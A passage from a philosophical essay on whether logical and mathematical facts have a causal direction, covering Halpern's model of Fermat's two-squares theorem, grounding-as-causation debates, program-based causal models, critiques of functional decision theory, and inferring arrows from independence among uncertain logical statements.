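The agent knows Fermat's theorem, so she knows that S = R if P = 1. The theorem does not cover P = 0. Neither 25 nor 33 is prime and both leave remainder 1, but 25 is 9 + 16, while 33 is not the sum of two squares. So she could not tell whether 4373 would be the sum of two squares if it were not prime. Halpern therefore gives her two models that differ only when P = 0. In that case, S = 0 in Model 1 and S = 1 in Model 2.

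Dividing by 4 is easy, so Halpern assumes that she knows that R = 1. She has not checked whether 4373 is prime. That leaves four settings that she considers possible:

| Setting | P | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, 4373 is prime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 1, 4373 is not prime | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2, 4373 is prime | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 2, 4373 is not prime | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formalism works even though the settings in which 4373 is not prime are impossible. An intervention such as do(R = 0) replaces the value of R and recomputes S, without requiring a cause to act on the number. If P = 1, this intervention makes S = 0 in both models.

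Some facts explain S = 1 for this agent if they meet the following conditions:

- Wherever those facts and S = 1 hold together, at least one of the facts is a cause of S = 1 or part of a cause.
- Setting those facts by intervention makes S = 1 in every setting she considers possible.
- No smaller selection of the facts would meet both of these conditions.
- In at least one setting, the facts and S = 1 hold together.

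Halpern calls the explanation nontrivial if there is also a setting in which S = 1 but the proposed facts do not all hold. Otherwise, she would already know those facts once she learned that S = 1.

In the simplest case, a fact is a cause of S = 1 if S would have been 0 without it. If a match and lightning are each enough to start a fire, preventing the fire requires removing both. Halpern therefore counts the pair as the cause and each member as part of the cause.

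The explanation "4373 is prime and leaves remainder 1" passes. In both settings where 4373 is prime, do(R = 0) makes S = 0, so R = 1 is a cause. Setting P and R to 1 makes S = 1 in all four settings, by Fermat's theorem. Neither fact explains S = 1 alone. The remainder does not guarantee S = 1 in Model 1 if 4373 is not prime. Primality does guarantee S = 1, since the agent knows the remainder, but primality is not a cause in Model 2, because 4373 would have been the sum of two squares anyway. The remainder therefore belongs in the explanation even though the agent already knew it. The explanation is also nontrivial, because in Model 2 S = 1 even if 4373 is not prime.

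### The calculation as an explanation

To include the calculation, Halpern adds a variable Q, which is 1 if 4373 = 62² + 23². If Q = 1, then S = 1, whatever the other values are. If Q = 0, the old equations apply. The agent now considers eight settings, because Q can be 0 or 1 in each of the original four.

Setting Q to 1 always makes S = 1, so the calculation is sufficient. Halpern thinks it fails the condition about causes. Suppose that 4373 is prime, leaves remainder 1 and equals 62² + 23². Under do(Q = 0), the theorem still guarantees that S = 1. By his count, the calculation is a cause in only one setting, where Model 1 holds, 4373 is not prime, and Q = 1. He therefore calls it a partial explanation, meaning one that meets the definition with a probability below 1. The probability that the agent gives to that setting determines how good the explanation is.

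Halpern allows joint causes, which makes this verdict doubtful. When Q = 1, removing the remainder makes no difference either, because the calculation still guarantees S = 1. The explanation from the theorem passes in such settings only because the remainder and the calculation are a joint cause, like the match and the lightning. The calculation is part of that same cause, so it should pass too. Even in Model 2 with 4373 not prime, we can make S = 0 by removing the calculation, making 4373 prime and changing its remainder, and no smaller change would work. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes 62² + 23² a full explanation. A stricter rule requiring at least one proposed fact to be a cause on its own would exclude it, but would also make the explanation from the theorem only partial.

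Halpern also ranks the two explanations without relying on this condition, by how probable each is given that 4373 is the sum of two squares. There are 669 primes below 5,000, and about half of them leave remainder 1, but only one number equals 62² + 23², so an agent who reasons this way will find "prime with remainder 1" more likely. But probability may not be what mathematicians admire in Fermat's theorem.

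Halpern also uses the agent's point of view to answer Lange's objection that counterfactual theories allow too many explanations, such as that 123,321 is divisible by 37 because 123,284 is. Halpern accepts that this could be an explanation, but only for an agent whose model has a variable for 123,284. Most models will not have one, since the variables represent what is salient to the agent. He would find the explanation reasonable if people had just been discussing 123,284 and its divisibility by 37. He also ranks explanations by quality and believes, though he has no formal proof, that his ranking will agree well with the judgements of working mathematicians.

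Salience may explain why nobody mentions 123,284, but it is a poor guide to the direction of an arrow. People who had been discussing 123,321 could just as well use it to explain why 123,284 is divisible by 37. If an agent and her predictor had different conversations beforehand, they would draw opposite arrows.

### An equation that fits both ways

Fermat's theorem does not favour either direction. It has three variables and so eight combinations of values, and we can look for a number with each:

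| Odd prime? | Remainder 1? | Sum of two squares? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | 7 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| No | Yes | No | 33 |
| No | No | Yes | 18 |
| No | No | No | 12 |

For odd primes, the answers about the remainder and the squares always match. Halpern writes this as S = R, with the remainder upstream. We could also write R = S, with the squares upstream. Both equations fit every number in the table, but they give different results under intervention. Suppose P = 1. In Halpern's model, do(R = 0) makes S = 0, so 4373 gets the same values as 7. But do(S = 0) leaves R = 1, a combination no odd prime has. In the reversed model, do(S = 0) makes R = 0, while do(R = 0) leaves S = 1, another combination no odd prime has. In both models, the theorem can fail only when we intervene on the downstream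 variable.

Halpern's conditions take the equations as given, so they do not help us choose between the two models. For an agent who already knows that 4373 is an odd prime, one model says that its remainder on division by 4 causes it to be a sum of two squares, and the other model reverses the direction.

Someone who thought that arrows should follow the simplest proof would even reverse Halpern's arrow, so that it ran from the squares to the remainder. Every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so if two squares have an odd sum, one leaves 0, the other leaves 1, and the sum leaves 1. Here 62² leaves 0 and 23² leaves 1. This short proof does not require 4373 to be prime, and the proof in Halpern's direction is much harder.

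The same thing happens with Halpern's other example, a polynomial f for which f(2) = 0. He thinks the best explanation is that x − 2 is a factor of f, and puts this fact upstream. But he also expects the agent to know that x − 2 is a factor exactly when f(2) = 0. Students often reason in the other direction. For x² − 5x + 6, they try 2, get 4 − 10 + 6 = 0, and conclude that x − 2 is a factor.

An agent could also be unsure which way an arrow points. Halpern's framework can represent this doubt by letting the agent consider several models possible, including some with S = R and some with R = S. In the reversed models, fixing R at 1 does not change S, so the remainder no longer guarantees a sum of squares in every setting. It is then at best a partial explanation, and its quality depends on how probable the agent thinks Halpern's direction is. The agent still needs a reason to resolve the doubt.

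### Choosing what to define first

For Gijsbers, that reason is the choice of definitions. He calls a change made with the definitions held fixed a quasi-intervention. Two lists of numbers show how the choice matters:

Terms: 1, 5, 28, 3, 2, 47, 3

Totals: 1, 6, 34, 37, 39, 86, 89

Suppose we start with the terms and define each total as the sum of the terms so far. The totals keep rising because every term is positive. It would be odd to say that the terms are positive because the totals rise. But we could start with the totals and define each term as the difference between one total and the previous one. Now the terms are positive because the totals are positive and keep rising. The lists are the same in both cases, and only the order of definition has changed.

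The order also affects what a quasi-intervention does. If we start with the terms and change the third from 28 to 24, the third total falls to 30, and every later total also falls by 4. If we start with the totals and change the third from 34 to 30, the third term becomes 24 and the fourth rises from 3 to 7, but the later totals don't change. The method is more useful than an appeal to what sounds right because it gives definite answers, but the original lists don't determine which answer to use.

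Gijsbers thinks we can also use definitions to defend some inductive explanations against Lange's argument that they are circular. Peano arithmetic takes as axioms that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor that is also a number. So the fact that 0 is a number helps explain why 4 is a number, and not the other way round. He accepts that different axioms might reverse the direction of explanation.

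Gijsbers does not regard this dependence on practice as a defect of mathematical explanation, because he finds it in causal explanation too. The pressure of the gas in a pressure cooker depends on its temperature, its volume and the number of particles. We explain the pressure by the temperature, although we could also raise the pressure by denting the cooker to reduce the volume. Gijsbers suggests that we prefer the first explanation because people usually heat pressure cookers rather than dent them.

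The comparison does not fully support his argument. Custom may determine which intervention we mention, but a hammer would raise the pressure whatever our customs were. With the lists, our choice of definition determines the result itself. If two agents started with different definitions, neither could show by experiment that the other was wrong.

### Grounding as a kind of causation

The direction of the arrows would be less arbitrary if some mathematical facts determined others much as causes determine their effects. Jonathan Schaffer has proposed understanding grounding this way and using structural equations for both grounding and causation. The roots of the graph then represent more fundamental facts instead of earlier conditions. The value of "A and B" is the minimum of the values of A and B, and the value of "A or B" is the maximum. These equations distinguish the conjunction from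 the disjunction, which arrows for partial grounds could not do.

Wilson (2018), in *Metaphysical Causation*, goes further and argues that grounding is a kind of causation. Laws of nature connect the throw of a stone to the window it breaks, but no law of nature connects Socrates to the set that contains only him, so Wilson calls this second connection metaphysical causation. He also applies the idea to arithmetic, with a model in which whether the proposition that 1 + 1 = 3 is false depends on whether 1 + 1 = 3.

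This view is attractive partly because it replaces two basic notions with one, and partly because people readily combine the two kinds of connection. When a bowler's ball hits the wicket in cricket, physics explains the impact and the rules of the game make the batsman out, but we still say that the delivery caused him to be out. If Wilson is right, it is not unusual that the graphs of functional decision theory also mix the two kinds of connection.

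Wilson's theory helps less with finding the arrows. He excludes a conditional that many people accept, that if Socrates's set had not existed, Socrates would not have existed either. His reason is that it runs the wrong way, from the less fundamental to the more fundamental. To tell which way is wrong, we need an appropriate model, which he describes as one that correctly captures the causal structure. He admits that this does not reduce causation to anything else, but replies that interventionist theories of ordinary causation have the same limitation. That is a fair defence, but we cannot test a model of Fermat's theorem by experiment, as we can a model of a fire.

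Bernstein argues in *Grounding is not Causation* that the resemblance between grounding and causation is mostly superficial. Causation usually takes time and often transfers energy, as when one domino knocks over another. Both features help give causation a direction, and grounding has neither. Philosophers often assume that grounding runs one way because they want it to arrange reality in layers, but wanting a relation that does this is no evidence that one exists. Bernstein also points out that causes and effects are separate in a way that grounds and what they ground are not. A god who made both conjuncts true would not have to do anything more to make the conjunction true, whereas a god who made the first domino fall would still have to make the second one fall.

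Wilson responds to the complaint that grounding does not seem like causation by proposing that we revise what we call causation. He compares this to how biologists reclassified birds as dinosaurs even though birds did not look like what people had meant by "dinosaur". His proposal does not answer Bernstein's point about direction, because extending the word "causation" to grounding gives us nothing to replace time or energy as evidence about which way an arrow runs.

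Extending causal modelling to grounding may also damage the theory of causation. Andersen argues in *Running Causation Aground* that forcing the fit distorts the features that made causal modelling attractive.

### What makes a model apt

A structural equation model can be consistent and still be a bad model of its subject. Jansson (2016), in *When Are Structural Equation Models Apt?*, asks how we know that a model has suitable variables and arrows. In her causal example, a hiker sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The fall causes the ducking, which causes the survival, but most people would deny that the fall causes the survival.

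A model with variables for the fall, the ducking and the survival gives this result. Suppose we add a variable for whether the boulder is about to reach the hiker's head. We can now hold this variable at "yes" while supposing that the boulder never fell. The hiker then has no warning, does not duck, and dies. By this test, the fall did cause the survival, because the hiker would have died without it. We reject the expanded model because we know that boulders do not appear from nowhere. This knowledge is empirical and might not apply to, say, subatomic particles.

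Jansson argues that we have no comparable knowledge about grounding. Take the following facts, which fit her example:

91 is divisible by 7.

91 is odd and divisible by 7.

91 is divisible by 7 or by 5.

The last fact holds because 91 is divisible by 7. But making the conjunction true would also make the disjunction true, so we might be tempted to draw an arrow from the conjunction to the disjunction as well. If we then hold the conjunction at 1 and set "91 is divisible by 7" to 0, the disjunction is still true. Jansson concludes that divisibility by 7 doesn't count as the ground in this model. It would still count under a test that let the conjunction change too, so this problem depends partly on the test. Her question about evidence remains. The models with and without the extra arrow differ only in the impossible case where "91 is odd and divisible by 7" is true and "91 is divisible by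 7" is false, and we can't learn what would happen in that case from experience of how disjunctions behave.

Jansson concludes that aptness must come from general principles, and that explanations by grounding therefore resemble explanations by laws more than causal explanations. The grounding rules for logical words exclude the extra arrow, because "91 is odd and divisible by 7" is not one of the disjuncts. But they do not settle which way the arrow runs between the fact about 4373's remainder and the fact about its squares, because neither fact is built out of the other.

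Koslicki (2015), in *Where grounding and causation part ways*, finds a related problem in Schaffer's requirements for his models. In a causal model, different variables should represent distinct events, which neither coincide nor overlap. We can check this without knowing what causes what. For grounding, Schaffer weakens the requirement to non-identity, and explains the stronger notion of distinctness as the absence of any grounding connection. Koslicki objects that this is circular. We cannot use the model to find out whether two facts have a grounding connection if we must know that before we build it.

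She also doubts that the dependence runs only one way. A shirt is red because it is maroon, but it would still be red if it were crimson, and any red shirt must be some particular shade of red. Similarly, we might say that 4373 is odd because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. It would still be odd if the remainder were 3, and any odd number must leave remainder 1 or 3. A graph with a single arrow from the remainder to oddness shows that the remainder determines whether the number is odd, but omits the limit that being odd places on the remainder.

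### Varying one fact at a time

James Woodward, who developed an interventionist theory of causation, describes a condition called independent fixability. A set of variables meets this condition if we can set each variable to any of its values, whatever values we give the others. The variables for the fire meet it because a ranger can soak the patch so that a dropped match does not light it, or light the patch with a flare when nobody has dropped a match. Woodward does not require every model to meet this condition, but he thinks it separates causal dependence from dependence that comes from logic, mathematics or definitions.

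The variables for 4373 fail the condition, because nobody can make an odd prime leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and also stop it from being the sum of two squares. Choosing a different number does not help, as the empty rows in the table show. Wilson accepts that metaphysical causation violates the condition, and calls the appeal to impossible interventions "a feature, not a bug". If we want to intervene on mathematical facts, we probably have to agree with him. But then the equations determine what happens in the impossible cases, so we can no longer use those cases to check the equations.

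Halpern keeps the impossible cases manageable by using very few variables. His model contains nothing about the divisors of 4373, so setting P to 0 does not raise the question of which number divides it. He acknowledges that restricting the language this way lets him avoid worrying about what else is true. This is reasonable when the only question is why 4373 is the sum of two squares. An agent facing Newcomb's problem can leave out less, because her function may use the same arithmetic that determines the payoffs.

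## Reading direction from the order of computation

A program computes some values from others, in an order set by its code. We can therefore treat its lines as structural equations, overwrite one variable with a wrong number and see which others change. We can't change a mathematical fact itself, such as the remainder 4373 leaves when divided by a given number, but we can carry out these interventions on a program. This makes the approach the most concrete proposal for giving logical facts a direction.

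### Overwriting a variable

In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard treats an intervention as a change to a program's code. The altered program first sets the chosen variables to the chosen values, then runs as before but ignores any later instruction to change those variables.

Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, gives a small example. A program reads a memory cell, X₀. If X₀ contains a 1, the program writes a 1 into another cell, X₁, and otherwise it stops. Both cells start at 0, so an ordinary run leaves them at 0. If we hold X₀ at 1, X₁ becomes 1. If we hold X₁ at 1, X₀ stays at 0. So "if X₀ were 1, X₁ would be 1" is true of this program and the reverse conditional is false, and we can tell this from how the program runs, without relying on what sounds right.

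Icard draws an arrow from X to Y if changing X can change Y while everything else stays the same. More exactly, there must be two interventions that fix every variable except Y, differ only in the value they give to X, and lead to different values of Y.

This method has an advantage over the equations for Fermat's theorem. A memory cell can hold any number whatever the other cells hold, so the variables meet Woodward's condition of independent fixability. A sceptic can check an arrow by running the altered program.

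### The divisor and the multiple

For example, the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is 6, the largest number that divides both. Their least common multiple is 36, the smallest positive number that both divide. For any two positive whole numbers, the greatest common divisor times the least common multiple equals the product of the two numbers. Here 6 × 36 = 12 × 18 = 216, so we can work out either result from the other.

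A divisor-first program uses Euclid's method to find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18. It divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and then 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so the divisor is 6. It then divides the product of the two numbers, 216, by 6 to get their least common multiple, 36.

A multiple-first program goes through the multiples of 18 until it reaches 36, the first one that 12 divides. It then divides 12 × 18 = 216 by 36 to get the greatest common divisor, 6.

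A program that factors first writes 12 as 2² × 3 and 18 as 2 × 3². It then multiplies the lower power of each prime to get the greatest common divisor, 2 × 3, and the higher power of each to get the least common multiple, 2² × 3².

The graphs of the three programs are different:

Divisor → Multiple

Multiple → Divisor

Divisor ← Prime factors → Multiple

So are the effects of overwriting a result:

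| Program | Multiple, if we set the divisor to 3 | Divisor, if we set the multiple to 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisor-first | 72 | 6 |
| Multiple-first | 36 | 3 |
| Factor-first | 36 | 6 |

In the factor-first program, we could also get a divisor of 3 by overwriting the 2² in 12 with 1, and the multiple would then be 18. So if the divisor were 3, the multiple could be 72, 36 or 18. All three programs give the right results for every pair of positive whole numbers, so nothing about 12 and 18 favours one of these answers, and the direction comes from the program.

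We can overwrite a program's variable without the contradictions that come from supposing that 13 is composite, because a memory cell labelled "divisor" can contain a 3. But the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18 is still 6. The intervention shows how the computer would behave after the change. To learn anything about the numbers from this, we would need a reason to treat one program as a model of them.

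### When a program behaves like equations

Programs do not always have graphs as tidy as these. In one of Icard's examples, Bea and Cam would each like to help their neighbour Alf if he is in trouble, but neither wants to help if the other already is. On hearing of trouble, each looks to see whether the other is there. If not, each sets off and never looks again. The program has four lines, and every variable starts at "no":

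If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not helping, Bea intends to help.

If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not helping, Cam intends to help.

If Bea intends to help, she helps.

If Cam intends to help, Cam helps.

If we set "Alf is in trouble" to "yes", Bea and Cam both end up helping. If we also hold "Bea is helping" at "yes" from the start, Cam stays at home. No structural equation model allows both results, because in such a model, if A would make B and C true, then A and B together would also make C true. The program breaks this rule because it matters whether Bea is there from the start or arrives later. Its graph also has a cycle, in which each neighbour's helping affects the other's intention. We could remove the cycle by using separate variables for earlier and later times.

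Ibeling and Icard (2018) worked out the logic of such conditionals in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*. They count "if A were true, B would be true" as true of a program if every run that stops, with A held fixed, leaves B true. Their logic is weaker than the logic of structural equations or possible worlds. It keeps the rule that A would be true if A were true, and it lets us draw ordinary logical conclusions from whatever else would be true, but it loses the rule that Bea and Cam violate.

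Some conditionals are trivially true, as counterpossibles are on the standard semantics. Suppose a program counts down from 10 and stops at 0. If we hold the counter at 5, the program never stops, so it is true both that some other cell would contain a 1 and that the same cell would contain a 0. Ibeling and Icard exclude this with an extra axiom, which is valid for programs that stop under every intervention.

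A program can also detect an intervention by trying to flip a variable and then checking whether its value changed. If it didn't, something is holding the variable in place, and the program can switch to different instructions. It might do this even if we hold the variable at the value it would have had anyway. Such a program lacks separability, because overriding one variable changes the rules for the others.

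In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019), Ibeling and Icard found conditions that rule out all this behaviour. The program must write each variable only once and produce a complete result under every computable intervention. Holding a variable at its actual value must change nothing, and the variables must have an order in time, with influence running only from earlier ones to later ones. Programs that meet these conditions support exactly the same conditionals as structural equation models with computable equations. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the result to programs that use random bits. The divisor programs can meet the conditions if we specify what happens when someone sets a result to 0, since they might otherwise divide by 0.

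An agent may still have trouble finding the arrows. Icard proves that no algorithm can always tell whether one variable influences another. Suppose a program runs another program on the number in X and writes the result into Y. X influences Y exactly when the other program gives different results for different numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find an arrow if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. This is awkward for functional decision theory, because its advice in the smoking lesion problem depends on a missing arrow. But for short programs, we can usually read the graph off the code.

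A program that meets every condition is still only a candidate for a causal model. Ibeling and Icard point out that we also need a reason to think its parts correspond to the process that produced the data. Meteorologists can compare a weather simulation with the weather, but no process produced the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, so we have nothing to compare the three programs with.

Icard wants to understand how people reason and talk about what would have happened. He suspects that people may not sharply separate causal from logical dependence, and he treats "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" like a claim about dropping the vase. He also accepts that the programmer has some choice about which way the dependence runs. In one of his programs, the number of students at an exam determines which students are there, and he notes that he could have made the number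 depend on the students instead. This choice is harmless if the arrows describe a program in somebody's head, but it would be a problem for a logical graph if an agent and her predictor computed the same two numbers in different orders.

### One function, two calculators

FDT supposes that a mathematical function returned something else wherever anyone computes it, rather than intervening on a cell in one machine. The difference is between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains four letters if we count each mark on the page (tokens), and two if we count kinds of letter (types). A computation is likewise a type, and each run of it on a particular machine is a token.

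Cutting a wire in one calculator changes one token and leaves the rest alone. A change to the type would affect them all. Levinstein and Soares reason that many things can carry out the same function, so when an FDT agent imagines it returning something else, she imagines all of them changing together. For two calculators that are adding 6288 and 1048, the graph is:

Display in London ← What 6288 + 1048 equals → Display in Sydney

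A shared design might explain why both machines add, but the designers need not have worked out this particular sum. Two calculators with no shared history would also agree. The sum seems to explain why both displays show 7336 and not 7337, while a faulty calculator that shows 7335 does not change the sum.

One objection to this graph is that a function cannot determine its outputs, because its outputs make it the function it is. In mathematics, a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, and a function that paired them with 7337 would not be addition. If sets depend on their members, and we represent a function as a set of pairs, the arrow should run from the pairs to the function. A similar objection applies to physical machines. We look at what a machine displays to find out whether it adds, so perhaps the displays determine the function.

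The mistake in the physical version is to confuse two facts: which function a machine computes, which depends on the machine, and what addition returns for 6288 and 1048, which does not. A defender of FDT can answer the mathematical version by identifying the function with a rule, such as column addition, that determines the answers even to sums nobody has tried. But such a rule is a program, and many different programs can compute the same function.

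The choice of program matters when we suppose that an output is different. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks whether we can then hold the function's other outputs fixed. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337. What would 6288 + 1049 be? If a machine looks up its answers in a table, we can change the first entry and leave the second at 7337. If it adds by counting upwards, the second sum is one more than the first, so it becomes 7338. If it adds in columns, we could get 7337 by making 8 + 8 equal 17, which leaves 6288 + 1049 alone but changes 18 + 18 from 36 to 37. We can't choose between these from addition itself, considered as a pairing of inputs with outputs. Schwarz warns that if the other outputs change as well, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

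Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, also thinks that the supposition is too general. We understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, but what a function returns has no place or time. In one of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. A defender might accept this advice, but the example shows that supposing a change to a type can mean supposing changes to events before the agent's birth.

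Further, if an agent stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, her probabilities are no longer coherent. Schwarz wonders why she doesn't instead suppose the ordinary contingent claim that she is the kind of agent who chooses a particular act.

Overwriting a memory cell avoids these problems because it happens at one place and time and involves no contradiction. But it changes only one token. We could try to change the type by overwriting the same cell in every machine that runs the program. Each of these changes would also be possible, but we would have to know which machines to include.

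### Which machines run the same algorithm?

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about which machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, it would display −7336. If the sign means what it means to us, the machine adds and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm from ours. If people there write positive numbers with that sign, it runs the same algorithm in a different notation. The physical process is the same on both readings. MacAskill concludes that even when a predictor simulates the agent, whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does FDT's advice.

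This example is less damaging than it looks. The sum is upstream of both displays on either reading, and one reading just adds a step that reverses the sign. Even if we treated −7336 as the basic result and said that our own calculators remove the sign, the two displays would still change together, which is all an FDT agent needs to know.

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most theories of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's steps. If we can choose the map freely, very many processes run very many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If we then suppose that the algorithm returned something else, we must also suppose that the economy was different, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice. A defender could accept only maps that are simple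 and that work for inputs we have not tried. This would exclude the economy, because nobody could use it to predict what the agent would do in a new problem. But simplicity comes in degrees, while an arrow is either in the graph or not.

MacAskill imagines gradually complicating a process like the smoking lesion until it resembles a predictor who models the agent. At some point a tiny change would switch FDT's advice. Abram Demski, who defends theories like FDT, replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that CDT's advice could switch just as suddenly after a small adjustment to a coin that decides between two causal structures. He seems right that a sudden switch is not a fault in itself. However, a CDT agent can calculate where the switch occurs, and nobody has yet explained how an FDT agent could do so.

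Demski thinks there are also other reasons we need facts about which algorithms are running. For example, anyone who believes that an animal's suffering depends on the computations in its brain already relies on such facts. Soares and Fallenstein raise a related difficulty for CDT. An accurate causal description of an agent would have nodes for transistors or neurons but no single node for "the agent's action", so a CDT agent must also decide which physical parts to group together.

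These replies show that rival theories share some of the problem, but they don't solve it. Demski agrees that a good theory should not imply that most processes run many algorithms at once, and calls this one of the main obstacles. He suggests that logical counterfactuals could be partly subjective, like a Bayesian's starting probabilities, but admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less.

Ordinary translation causes less trouble. Suppose a programmer disguises the divisor-first program by doubling its inputs and halving the divisor it finds. For 12 and 18, the disguised version finds the greatest common divisor of 24 and 36, which is 12, and returns 6. We can prove that doubling two numbers always doubles their greatest common divisor, so we know without running either version that both return the same divisor for every input. Similarly, an agent could prove that a copy of her code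 in another programming language will choose as she does, before she knows what she will choose. Such a proof meets the requirement of availability. She could still fail to recognize a better-disguised copy, since no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output.

A proof that two programs agree does not provide an arrow between them, because agreement is symmetric. FDT doesn't need an arrow here because it gives both programs a single node. But we can also prove that the divisor-first and multiple-first programs agree on every input. If that is enough for them to share a node, the graph leaves out the order of steps inside each program, which we were using to determine direction. If it isn't enough, two agents who always make the same choices but calculate in different orders get separate nodes with no arrow between them.

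### Where computation gives an order

The order of computation settles the direction in some cases. Once we have chosen a program, its variables and its input, the code determines which values are upstream of which. The order can also connect values in two programs if one calls the other. Suppose a program sorts 12 red beads and 18 blue beads into as many identical bags as possible. It calls the divisor-first program, gets 6, and calculates that each bag holds 30/6 = 5 beads. The divisor is upstream of the number of beads per bag, and setting it to 3 would put 10 beads in each bag. Similarly, if a predictor's program calls the agent's program, the agent's output is upstream of the prediction.

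Most mathematical facts are not the output of any particular program, and it is hard to say which computation is the right one. We could choose the fastest. For large numbers, Euclid's method is much quicker than going through multiples, so programmers usually find the greatest common divisor first and use it to get the least common multiple. The arrow would then run from the divisor to the multiple. But if the numbers are already written as products of primes, we can read off both results without using either to find the other. A programmer might also find a faster way to compute the multiple, which could reverse the arrow even though nothing about 12 and 18 had changed.

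The method works even less well for general theorems. No program can check every pair of positive integers to confirm that their greatest common divisor times their least common multiple equals their product. A computer can search for proofs and list the theorems it finds, but the order of the list depends on the search procedure. If later proofs use earlier theorems, the arrows can follow the proofs, but their direction then depends on the axioms the search started from. Starting from arithmetical comprehension would put it upstream of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, and starting from the theorem would reverse the arrow.

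## Inferring direction from uncertainty about logical facts

Someone who has not run any of the three divisor programs can still assign probabilities to their results. She might think that two large numbers are unlikely to have a greatest common divisor above 100, then change her mind when she learns their least common multiple. Statisticians use patterns of correlation to infer causal arrows between physical variables. An agent who is uncertain about some logical facts could try the same method on her own probabilities.

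### Arrows from independence

In the forest, a dropped match and a lightning strike are independent, which means that learning about one does not change the probability of the other. If we know that the patch burned, this is no longer true. The probability of a match is then about 0.53. It rises to 1 if we also learn that there was no lightning, because something must have lit the patch, and it falls back to 0.1 if we learn that there was. When two variables are independent until we learn a third that is related to both, this suggests that two arrows meet at the third:

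Match → Fire ← Lightning

Other patterns don't reveal a direction. Suppose that fires usually produce visible smoke. Matches and smoke then go together, but once we know whether there was a fire, the match tells us nothing more about the smoke. Three graphs predict this pattern:

Match → Fire → Smoke

Match ← Fire ← Smoke

Match ← Fire → Smoke

Statisticians call graphs that predict the same independences Markov equivalent.

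*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the two assumptions on which the method relies. Under the causal Markov condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. Under faithfulness, we prefer graphs whose arrows account for every independence we observe. We need faithfulness because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences and therefore fits any data. An independence that the arrows do not account for would require several influences to cancel exactly. If the strengths of those influences are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of exact cancellation is zero.

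*Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* describes an invented population in which 10% of people who exercise are overweight, compared with 28% of those who don't. In the full table, weight and Internet use are each related to exercise but not to each other, so the arrows run from both of them to exercise. In this population, being overweight makes people less likely to exercise, rather than exercise keeping people thin.

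### Two unknown digits

This made-up example applies the method to logic. Let A be the statement that a certain digit of π, far beyond any our agent has looked up, is less than 5. Let B be the same statement about a far digit of √2. Five of the ten digits are less than 5, so she gives each statement a probability of 1/2. She knows of no connection between them, so she treats them as independent.

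Suppose A and B are independent and each has a probability of 1/2. Let C be "A and B", which has a probability of 1/4. A is true whenever C is, so the probability that both are true is also 1/4. If A and C were independent, it would be 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. B and C are dependent for the same reason. Since A and B are the only independent pair, the arrows run from A and B to C. The grounding rule for "and" gives the same direction.

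Now let C be "exactly one of A and B is true", which has a probability of 1/2. A and C are both true when A is true and B is false, which has a probability of 1/4. This is exactly 1/2 × 1/2, so A and C are independent. So are B and C, and so are A and B. Yet any two of the three determine the other one. Three graphs fit equally well:

A → C ← B

A → B ← C

B → A ← C

Each graph accounts for one of the independences and treats the other two as coincidences.

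We can recover a direction by asking whether the digits are less than 6 instead of less than 5. A and B then each have probability 0.6, and C has probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If A and C were independent, both would be true with probability 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288, but the actual probability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A and B are now the only independent pair, so C is downstream again.

| C | P(A) and P(B) | P(A) × P(C) | P(A and C) | Where the arrows meet |
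|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | C |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | A, B or C |
| Exactly one of A and B | 0.6 | 0.288 | 0.24 | C |

The method finds that C depends on A and B when the question is about digits below 6, but not when it is about digits below 5. It is hard to believe that the dependence itself changes, so the method can evidently miss one. A statistician studying fires could dismiss the tie as an exact balance that almost never happens. This defence is weaker for logical facts, because 1/2 is the natural estimate for anyone who cannot predict the digit, not a value drawn from a continuous range. Such ties should therefore be common.

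### Prices for theorems

Standard probability theory does not allow the agent to have these probabilities, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. An agent who follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

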